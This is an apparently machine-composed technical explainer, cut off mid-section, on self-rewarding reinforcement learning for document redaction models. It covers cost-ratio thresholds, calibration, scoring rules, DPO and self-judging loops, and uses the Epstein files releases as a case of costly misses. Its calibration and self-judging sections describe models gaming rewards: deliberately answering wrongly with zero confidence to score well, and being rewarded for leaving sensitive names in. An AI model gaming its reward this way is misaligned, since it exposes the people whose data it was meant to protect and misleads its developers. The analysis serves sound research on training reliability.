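# Self-rewarding reinforcement learning when missed errors cost far more than false alarms

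## Redaction, unequal error costs and models that grade themselves

Redaction is the masking of sensitive items in a document before other people read it. Courts black out the names of minors, and government agencies cover private details in the files they publish. Language models now do part of this work. They can be improved through self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from its own judgments, the agreement among its answers or its confidence, instead of from outside labels. Redaction is a hard test for this method because leaving one victim's name in a file does far more harm than covering a harmless word, and a model that misses a name while redacting may well miss it again while grading.

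### A decision on every span

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) treats redaction as a decision about whether to mask each character of a text. It is easier to think in spans, which are short stretches such as a name or a number. Redaction leaves the rest of the text unchanged, whereas in anonymization a model rewrites the text so that a reader can no longer infer personal attributes from it.

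Take an invented line from a clinic's phone log:

> On Tuesday Dana Whitlock (born 4 May 1981, patient number 70931) rang from 555-0142 about visitor parking and Form 12.

Suppose a redactor handles its seven spans like this:

| Span | Ground truth | Redactor's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | harmless | removed | false alarm |
| Dana Whitlock | sensitive | removed | correct |
| 4 May 1981 | sensitive | removed | correct |
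| 70931 | sensitive | left in | miss |
| 555-0142 | sensitive | removed | correct |
| visitor parking | harmless | left in | correct |
| Form 12 | harmless | removed | false alarm |

Ground truth means labels that someone assigned independently of the redactor. A *miss* is a sensitive item left in the output, and a *false alarm* is a harmless item removed from it. *Recall* is the share of sensitive items that the redactor removed, here three of four, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of removed items that were sensitive, here three of five, or 60%.

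Neither number reflects how bad each mistake is. That requires the *cost ratio*, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. If the clinic would accept 50 needless removals to avoid exposing one patient number, its cost ratio is 50, and the output above costs 50 + 2 = 52, measured in false alarms. Blacking out all seven spans would cost only 3. The ratio also sets the decision threshold, the probability of being sensitive above which a span should be removed. A high ratio lowers this threshold and so favors heavy masking.

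### What a miss costs

A 2025 law, the Epstein Files Transparency Act, required the US Justice Department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, and to redact victims' names and private information. In February 2026 the department withdrew several thousand documents and media items after lawyers told a judge that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) describes names, email addresses and nude photographs that reviewers had left unredacted or only partly redacted. One woman wrote that she had received death threats after 51 entries included her private banking information.

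Many of the failures came from inconsistent redaction. Associated Press reporters found names that were blacked out in one version of a file but legible in another. In a set of more than 100 images of one young woman, reviewers had covered almost everything except the last picture, which showed her face. Michigan Public (2026) reported that first and last names were left visible in separate documents, where a reader could easily match them. In cases like these, one miss can identify someone even if the redactor gets nearly everything else right.

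Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials". The department's own figure, in CNN's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026), was a hundred times as high, at 0.1% of released pages, or over 3,000 of the more than 3 million released. A share of pages is the wrong measure because most pages presumably contain no victim's name. Recall is the share of victims' names that were redacted. ABC57's *Epstein victims' lawyers ask judges to force takedown of released files* reports that the lawyers pointed to an email that, they alleged, listed 32 underage victims with only one name redacted. Recall on that email would be about 3%, yet it adds perhaps one page to the department's count.

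Taking a file down does not undo the disclosure. The class action described by CNN says that about 100 people's identities were exposed, and that Google and others kept republishing the material after the Justice Department had removed it. In Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*, a woman suing as Jane Doe 1 similarly alleges that the unredacted documents stayed available on public websites. These are claims in lawsuits, but harm to individuals has also been reported independently. Reuters' *Epstein abused them. The Justice Department exposed them* (2026) follows a survivor who had already spoken publicly and received threats. The harassment intensified after her name appeared at least 46 times in unredacted documents, and classmates taunted her 12-year-old daughter. Corrections were also allegedly incomplete. A minor's name allegedly appeared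 20 times in one document, and according to lawyers cited by KEYT, the department fixed three instances after they reported it.

Some exposures of this kind come from failed masking rather than a wrong decision about a span. In some of the Epstein files, the reviewer had chosen correctly, but a double click revealed the text beneath the black box. *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* (Gardner, 2026) describes an Australian case in which a man representing himself read the hidden text in documents that his opponents had produced. The opponents asked the court to halt the case permanently, arguing that they could no longer have a fair trial. A mechanical check of the output file can catch masking failures, whatever the training method. A miss in the narrower sense, where the redactor never recognizes the item as sensitive, is harder to catch.

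The Epstein release is useful here as a measure of the harm a miss can do, but it isn't evidence about AI either. The Justice Department blamed "technical or human error" and told CNN that 500 reviewers had looked at the files. According to a sworn declaration covered in Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), the department used Everlaw, a document review platform with AI features, but it was unclear whether reviewers used those features on the disputed excerpts.

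### What a false alarm costs

The same release also drew complaints that too much was redacted. Axios' *Epstein survivors criticize DOJ for failure to release all files* (2025) noted that all 119 pages of one grand jury document were blacked out. Representative Jamie Raskin, who read the unredacted files in February 2026, spoke of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions". His colleague Ro Khanna had the impression that reviewers had covered every woman's name without knowing who was a victim. That would be a crude way to raise recall, and it would lower precision.

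Some of these errors were easy to reverse, but a victim's name cannot be made private again once it has circulated. After Representative Thomas Massie objected in public, Blanche replied that the department had restored the name of a retired chief executive in one document and all non-victim names in another, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). The lawmakers had gained access to the files on a Monday, and the names were back by the next evening.

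Still, false alarms are somewhat harder to correct than the word "correctable" suggests. Massie could object because he had seen the unredacted text, which members of Congress read on four computers in a government office. An ordinary reader sees a black bar and cannot tell whether it hides a victim or an embarrassed executive. Victims can find their own names and complain. Misses therefore tend to be noticed, though too late to undo, while many false alarms that could be undone are never noticed. The department's redactions were examined only after outside pressure. Senator Murkowski's office published a letter asking the department's inspector general for an audit, partly because the redactions were so heavy, and in April Lowe (2026) reported in *Justice Department Epstein Files Compliance Audited by Watchdog* that one was starting.

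Over-redaction also defeats the purpose of publishing. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets members of the public request federal records, with exemptions for matters such as personal privacy and national security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the lawyer Adam Marshall sums up the law's core values as disclosing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. A redactor that blacks out everything never exposes anyone, but it also withholds all the non-exempt information. So the cost ratio is high but finite, and people can reasonably disagree about the number.

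Agencies now use software to make part of this trade-off. They received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft, the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone, and the Department of Health and Human Services is developing its own. Employees still review the AI's recommendations. David Cullier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, warned that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

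The HHS pilot shows why it matters to separate false alarms from misses. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) covered the pilot on November 30. In one run, the system applied 148,813 redactions to 13,089 pages in about eight hours, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. HHS reports an error rate below 5% without defining an error. If 5% of those redactions were needless, the system hid about 7,400 harmless items, which is a nuisance. If it instead missed 5% of the sensitive items, only human review would keep a similar number of private details from being published. HHS adds that reviewers found no unredacted names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked by hand, but it doesn't say how many pages they checked. It also says that analysts approve every suggestion. This guards well against false alarms but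 less well against misses, because the system makes no suggestion when it misses something, and an analyst has to read the unredacted text to find it.

### How a model learns from grades

The HHS overview describes what its system does but not how it was trained. A developer can improve a redaction model by giving it correct examples to copy, or by letting it try and then grading the attempts. The second approach is *reinforcement learning*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy redacts a document and receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Because the algorithm uses only the reward, it increases whatever the reward measures, whether or not that improves the redactions.

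Two training methods are common in work on self-grading. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a preferred and a rejected redaction of the same phone log, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy produces several redactions of the same log, say eight, and each is scored and treated as good or bad depending on whether it scores above or below the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that log, even if all eight leave the patient number in.

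The comparisons or scores often come from a *judge*, a language model that takes the original text, the redacted version and grading instructions as its prompt and returns a verdict or a score. A *self-judge* is a judge that is the policy itself or a copy of it.

### Why developers let the redactor grade itself

Good labels are scarce. Brynjólfsson and colleagues compare their benchmark with three widely used collections of labeled personal data, all synthetic. A typical sample in those collections has three to seven labeled items, while the median document in the benchmark, most of which is based on real sources, has 108. They labeled 200 such documents by hand, making 53,286 annotations. A training set would normally need many more documents.

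People also disagree about what should be redacted, and adding more annotators would not fully resolve that. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory is sensitive in a medical record. When 85 participants redacted documents from the benchmark, they agreed with its labels on 89.4% of the items classed as always sensitive, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context.

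The other reason is privacy, a concern specific to this kind of task. An annotator has to see the unredacted text to label it, so sending medical or legal files to an outside labeling firm discloses the details the redactor is supposed to protect. A judge model running on another company's servers raises the same problem. Organizations often want redaction to happen on their own machines, before any text leaves them. A self-judge can run on those machines too and grade thousands of outputs at little cost, but that doesn't make its grades accurate.

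### Two meanings of "false positive"

Papers on judges and papers on redaction use "false positive" for different mistakes, so a reader who assumes a single meaning will confuse the more serious error with the less serious one. In redaction, a positive is a sensitive span, so a false positive is a needless removal, the less serious error. In judging, a positive is usually a good output, so a false positive means the judge accepted bad work. If that work is a redaction with a patient number still in it, the judge's false positive lets through the redactor's false negative, which is the more serious error.

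It is safer to say *wrong pass* when the judge accepts a flawed output and *wrong fail* when it rejects a sound one.

| Redacted output | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a miss | wrong pass; the policy earns reward for a leak | correct |
| Contains only false alarms | wrong pass; the policy earns reward for needless masking | correct |
| Sound | correct | wrong fail; training pushes the policy away from good work |

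Errors in the top left cell do most of the harm, and a judge's overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 redactions, of which 20 contain a miss and 980 are sound. It accepts all the sound ones and 12 of the 20 with a miss. Its accuracy is 98.8%, but it has passed 60% of the redactions with a miss. In a finished system, those 12 errors would expose 12 documents. In training, they earn reward, so the policy becomes more likely to leave the same kinds of item in later documents.

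## How unequal costs set the decision threshold

A redactor is rarely certain about a span. "Form 12" in the clinic's phone log is probably a parking form, but it could be a consent form for some treatment, and a model can estimate the probability that it is. Whether a 2% chance justifies redacting it depends on how much worse it is to miss a sensitive span than to redact a harmless one.

### The rule for removing a span

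Let $p$ be the probability that a span is sensitive. Removing the span is a mistake only if it is harmless, so removal has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. Leaving it in is a mistake only if it is sensitive, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}},$$

and solving for $p$ gives the decision threshold:

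$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{1}{1+R},$$

where $R$ is the cost ratio. At a ratio of 100 the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the redactor should remove even a span that is 98% likely to be harmless.

| Cost ratio | Remove the span if its probability of being sensitive exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 50 | 1.96% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
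| 1,000 | 0.10% |

Elkan (2001) derived this rule for any decision between two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank rationally refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. When correct decisions also have costs, the formula uses only how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one. Multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so a clinic can use the cost ratio without assigning a dollar value to a leaked patient number.

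Standard training maximizes accuracy, which amounts to a cost ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%. A developer can correct for this in the training data or at the moment of decision. Correcting the data means multiplying the number of harmless examples by $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the desired threshold. At a cost ratio of 100 that factor is 1/100, so the developer keeps one harmless example in every hundred. Elkan recommended leaving the data alone and applying the threshold to the classifier's probabilities, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods. That argument doesn't transfer directly to language models, but applying the threshold to the probabilities also lets the clinic raise the ratio for one batch of files without retraining the model. However, the probabilities have to be accurate in a range that most people would just call "very unlikely".

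### How a small calibration error becomes expensive

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the spans it rates at 3%, about 3% should be sensitive. Suppose instead that a model rates each of 1,000 spans at 0.5%, but 3% of them are sensitive. At a cost ratio of 100, 0.5% is below the threshold, so the redactor leaves all 1,000 spans in the text.

| Decision on all 1,000 spans | Cost if 0.5% were correct | Cost at the true 3% |
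|---|---|---|
| Leave in | 5 misses = 500 | 30 misses = 3,000 |
| Remove | 995 false alarms = 995 | 970 false alarms = 970 |

Given its probabilities, the redactor chose correctly. It still cost the clinic 2,030 units more than removing everything would have.

Errors of this size can easily arise when the share of sensitive items changes. Elkan also gave a formula for adjusting a correct probability after such a change, provided that the items otherwise look the same. If 1% of spans were sensitive in the documents a developer used to calibrate the model, and 6% are sensitive in the files it now redacts, the odds on every span should rise by a factor of about 6.3. This raises a probability of 0.5% to 3.1%, so a model that still outputs 0.5% has almost exactly the error in the table.

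It barely affects the usual summary statistic, the *expected calibration error*. To compute this, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. They then average the gaps between each bin's mean stated probability and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If the 1,000 spans belong to a set of 10,000 and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the calibration error is 0.0025. A second model whose only fault is to rate 1,000 spans at 60% when 90% of them are sensitive has a calibration error of 0.03, twelve times as large, but this fault does no harm because the redactor removes those spans either way.

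Binning can even hide the error completely. Suppose the first model also gives 5% to another 1,000 spans, of which 2.5% are sensitive. All 2,000 spans fall in the bin from 0 to 10%. Their average rating is 2.75%, and 55 of them (2.75%) are sensitive, so the measured error is zero, but the loss of 2,030 units remains. To detect the error, an evaluator has to count the sensitive spans in a narrow range around the threshold, such as those rated below 2%, which requires human labels on spans that are nearly all harmless.

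### Scoring rules that reflect the cost ratio

Developers who want a single number for training or evaluation often use a *proper scoring rule*. It scores a stated probability once the outcome is known, and its expected value is best when the model states the true probability. One such rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for sensitive and 0 for harmless. If a model states $q$ when the true probability is $p$, its expected score is worse than the best possible by $(p-q)^2$. Near 1%, stating the true probability therefore improves the score very little. Stating 0.5% when the true probability is 3% worsens the expected score by 0.000625, while stating 60% when it is 90% worsens it by 0.09, or 144 times as much.

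To see where this preference comes from, imagine using the same stated probability at every possible threshold $t$, and charging $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. A sensitive span with stated probability $q$ becomes a miss at every threshold above $q$, so its total charge is

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2,$$

which is half its Brier score. The same calculation for a harmless span gives $q^2/2$. The Brier score thus weights all thresholds equally, and only 2% of its weight falls on thresholds below 2%.

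The weights can differ across thresholds. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that a score built this way from any continuous, non-negative weighting of thresholds makes the true probability an optimal answer, provided the integrals converge. If the weight is positive everywhere, it is the only optimal answer. A clinic that estimates the cost ratio at between 50 and 200 could concentrate the weight on thresholds between 0.5% and 2%. It should keep a little weight elsewhere. Otherwise, a model could state 3% or 90% for the same span and get the same score.

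*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score for question answering. At a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and abstaining scores 0. Redaction has the same structure if leaving a span in counts as answering "harmless" and removing it counts as abstaining. The penalty $t/(1-t)$ is then the cost ratio, and at a ratio of 100 the redactor should leave a span in only if it is at least 99% sure that the span is harmless. With equal weight on all $t$, a stated confidence $s$ scores $s$ if the answer is right and $s + \ln(1-s)$ if it is wrong. The logarithm falls without limit as $s$ approaches 1, so near-certain mistakes are penalized very heavily.

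The next table compares these measures on the two errors from the previous example. Log loss, another common proper score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The first row shows the plain gap between the stated and true probabilities, and the other rows show the expected loss per span from stating the wrong probability instead of the true one.

| Measure | States 0.5%, truth 3% | States 60%, truth 90% |
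|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | 0.025 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.0006 | 0.09 |
| Log loss | 0.029 | 0.226 |
| BAS | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| Actual cost at a ratio of 100 | 2.03 | 0 |

BAS comes closest among the general-purpose measures to ranking the two errors correctly, but it still ranks the harmless error as worse. Only a score that puts most of its weight near the actual threshold ranks them correctly. Wu and colleagues do allow for unequal weights in safety-critical uses.

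### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if rescaling the probabilities of all outputs whose probability is above some cutoff would lower the training loss, then training hasn't finished, because a large model can easily learn such a rescaling. In the plots they reprint for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D matched the observed frequencies well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

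Base models look worse in other tests. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics problems for every base model across several model families, mainly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on correctness then made the overconfidence worse. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. The GPT-4 plots use the probabilities of answer letters, whereas Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to write its confidence as a number.

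Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from some questions, so that low confidence was sometimes appropriate. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
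|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA from training on correctness alone is misleading. The calibration error of 0.37 equals the model's error rate, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as would happen if the model reported near-certainty every time. The Brier term corrected most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before answering helped less, lowering its calibration error only to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the best model's calibration error still averaged 21 percentage points, about twenty times the decision threshold at a cost ratio of 100.

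A calibration reward can also lower accuracy, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the developer doubles the Brier term, an honest answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues observed this in Qwen 2.5 (3B). On medium-difficulty questions from a modified HotpotQA, its accuracy was 42.5% after training on correctness alone and 23.2% with the doubled Brier term. With the Brier score as the only reward, accuracy was close to zero on all four of their datasets.

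A redactor that rates its own finished document can cheat like this by leaving a name in and correctly reporting low confidence in the result. This isn't possible when it rates individual spans, because it has no influence over whether a phone number is sensitive.

Tan and colleagues also found that, depending on how a reward weights the thresholds, the remaining errors lean towards overconfidence or caution. The reward they placed at the cautious end, which has the same formula as BAS, gave good calibration on one set of mathematics problems. But on the easy problems of another set, DeepMath-103K, its accuracy was only 33%, against 53% for training on correctness. In theory that reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but this doesn't guarantee that training with it preserves accuracy.

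There is some evidence that calibration transfers between subjects. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with proper scoring rules. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly. That may be a low bar, since twelve other models had calibration errors between 49% and 84% on the same questions in the *BAS* tests.

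Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model produces, which makes stated confidence hard to train. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models start out using a narrow range of values, which limits what training can explore. It proposes a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, with confidence targets taken from the model's own sampled attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. The same problem probably affects redaction, because if a model only writes 0%, 5% or 10%, the algorithm can never reward 1.5%. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead adds the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning to a Brier-based reward.

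Damani, Tan and their colleagues computed the calibration reward from known correct answers, which self-rewarding training doesn't have. If the model's own verdict replaces them, a proper scoring rule trains the model to predict that verdict. A model that always passes a certain kind of leaked name could learn to state a 0.5% chance that such a name is a leak and score almost perfectly.

### Stating the penalty in the task

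Kalai and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to grading. When a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They propose putting the penalty in the prompt by telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. In the clinic, the prompt might specify that one miss is as bad as 100 needless removals. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can in principle be the best at every threshold. Otherwise, a model that suits one clinic will be too cautious or too careless for another.

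*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, tested the idea by giving 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question when the prompt included the scoring and 0.05 when it didn't. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question. At a cost ratio of 9, a redactor with a similar record would do worse than one that blacks out everything. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may be better, but a ratio of 100 is also far more demanding than 9.

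Models can in principle be trained to follow such instructions, but they don't do so automatically. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains models to adapt their decisions to the stated target, and notes that an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to make models behave differently for different targets. A developer who writes a cost ratio into a redaction prompt should therefore test whether changing the number changes the redactions.

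### Calibration near 1%

None of these studies reports how well models are calibrated around a 1% threshold. The highest stated penalty, 9, corresponds to a threshold of 10%. Damani et al. and Tan et al. each used ten bins, which group all probabilities below 10% together. Answers given in whole percentages can also be too coarse. A threshold of 0.99% falls between 0% and 1%, so the redactor leaves in only the spans rated 0%.

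The closest evidence comes from *BAS*, because its score is very sensitive to near-certain mistakes. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored worse, −2.97 against Mistral's −1.26, because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. The equivalent mistake in redaction would be giving a sensitive span only a fraction of a percent chance of being sensitive.

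Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues then recalibrated the models by fitting a curve on a separate set of labeled answers to convert each stated confidence into an observed frequency. Llama's calibration error fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its score rose to 0.02. A model that never answers scores 0, and one that states Llama's overall accuracy of 19.4% for every question would also score about 0.02. Recalibration removed the false certainty without giving the model much ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A redactor could similarly be calibrated without distinguishing sensitive spans from others if it rated every span at the overall share of sensitive spans. If that share were above 1% and the cost ratio 100, it would black out the whole document.

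Small probabilities can be measured. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces proper scores for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. But those are the chances that a model will produce a particular harmful output, not the model's confidence about a span.

### Who sets the cost ratio

Even perfect probabilities and unlimited training data would not determine the cost ratio, which is a judgment about how much a patient's privacy is worth compared with a reader's access to the text. Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty reflecting real harm would be ideal but impractical, since it depends on the problem, the application and the users.

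The ratio also differs from item to item. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the threshold for refusal falls as the amount rises. A span of text has no such figure attached. If exposing a minor's name is 1,000 times as bad as a needless removal and exposing an office phone number is 10 times as bad, the thresholds are 0.1% and 9.1%. A single threshold of 0.99% would then leave in too many names and remove too many phone numbers. The harm also depends on who reads the text, since a patient number means nothing to a stranger but an abusive former partner may recognize it. In redaction, then, both the costs and the probabilities are unknown, and a system has to estimate them. Elkan (2001), in the newsletter *KDnuggets*, pointed to work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems of this kind.

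The rule also treats each span separately, even when several name the same person. If a document names a minor 20 times, as one of the Epstein files allegedly did, covering 19 of those mentions protects the child little more than covering none. A redactor with an independent 1% chance of missing each mention would miss at least one of the 20 in 18% of such documents. It makes more sense to decide once per person whether to redact, and apply that decision to every mention.

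Disagreement about the ratio may matter less than it seems, because it affects only spans whose probability falls between the two sides' thresholds. People who favor ratios of 50 and 200 would treat a span differently only if its probability were between 0.5% and 1.96%. The 1,000 spans in the earlier example had a true probability of 3%, so both would remove them, as would anyone with a ratio above 32. Relying on the model's stated probability of 0.5% would instead leave those spans in the document at any ratio below 199.

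## How a self-rewarding training loop works

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that many later studies of self-rewarding training extend or use as a baseline.

### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta that had so far only learned to predict text. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the model on human-written seed data. This included 3,200 good answers to requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The result is model M1.
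2. Collect new prompts. A language model sees eight example prompts and writes more like them. The authors used a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for this step to save time.
3. Have M1 write four different answers to each new prompt.
4. Have M1 grade each answer. The scoring prompt asks for a short justification and a total out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary from one run to the next, so M1 grades each answer three times and the authors take the average.
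5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if they tie.
6. Train M1 on these pairs with DPO. The result is M2, which then writes and grades the answers that produce M3.

A clinic training a redactor could skip the second step, since its own documents would serve as prompts, but it couldn't easily skip the grading examples. In the paper's experiments, a model trained without them often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4. The first round then yielded only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964.

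### From scores to preferences

For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ (here 0.1) controls how strongly the reference restrains the policy. The scores themselves don't appear in the formula. A pair scored 5 and 0 counts the same as a pair scored 4.3 and 4.0. So even if a judge deducted 50 points for a miss and one for a false alarm, that ratio would affect only which redactions end up in the pair.

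Suppose the policy writes four redactions of the clinic's phone log, and the judge doesn't classify the patient number as sensitive. All four mask the name, the birth date and the phone number.

| Redaction | Patient number | Harmless spans removed | Actual cost at a ratio of 50 | Errors the judge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | masked | none | 0 | 1 |
| B | masked | Tuesday, Form 12 | 2 | 3 |
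| C | left in | none | 50 | 0 |
| D | left in | Tuesday | 51 | 1 |

The judge counts masking the patient number as a needless removal, so it ranks C best and B worst. Training then raises the probability of a redaction with a penalty of 50 relative to one with a penalty of 2.

The rejected answer seems to matter a good deal. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model by imitation alone, adding 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the seed data, they saw no improvement.

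### Results over three iterations

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people had ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

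The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests for which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. The rates doubled, but answers became more than twice as long, and the paper notes that length correlates with estimated quality. A small blind comparison, judged by the researchers themselves, showed the same trend as GPT-4's judgments. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of the early methods and proposes having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

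The judging results are more relevant to redaction. Most of the judge's improvement came from outside the loop. The 1,630 grading examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding then added 3 points. Those examples depended on human rankings, because model-written grades were kept only if they ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

The last row is the closest thing in the study to a pass verdict. People ranked fewer than half of the perfect-scoring answers first. Prompts had fewer than three ranked answers on average, so picking at random would find the top answer roughly 35% of the time. The perfect-scoring answers that people didn't rank first aren't necessarily wrong passes, since a second-ranked answer can still be good, but a perfect score wasn't strong evidence of quality.

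### Repeating the loop

Yuan and colleagues stopped after three models and called their results preliminary. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, continued to M6 with a Llama 3 model roughly a tenth the size. They scored answers by log-probability relative to the initial model, because prompting a model this small to judge answers lowered performance in the first round. Average accuracy on five science, commonsense and mathematics tests rose from 80.2% at M1 to 81.0% at M2, then fell in every round to 68.6% at M6. The older Llama 2 got worse immediately, dropping from 49.4% to 40.1% by M3.

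The grader seems to be the main problem. Llama 2's score rose to 59.4% over the same rounds when a specialized external reward model, helped by the tests' labels, ranked the answers instead.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have the current model and its predecessor rank the same five answers. The less the two rankings agree, the more weight training gives to the reversed preference, so doubtful pairs influence the model less. With this change, Llama 3 peaked at 83.7% in M4 and had fallen only about one percentage point by M6. For a redactor, such disagreement could flag borderline items like Form 12, but not a patient number that both models miss, since their rankings would then agree.

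### Three sources of self-reward

Besides using a judging prompt, a model can produce its own reward from agreement among samples or from its confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) survey both methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

In an **agreement** reward, the policy answers the same question several times, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. A softer variant scores each answer by the share of samples that agree with it. This suits mathematics, where answers are short and easy to compare. Whole redactions would rarely match, since the seven spans of the phone log alone allow 128 versions, so a developer would have to take the vote separately for each span. If six of eight samples leave the patient number in, the reward favors leaving it in.

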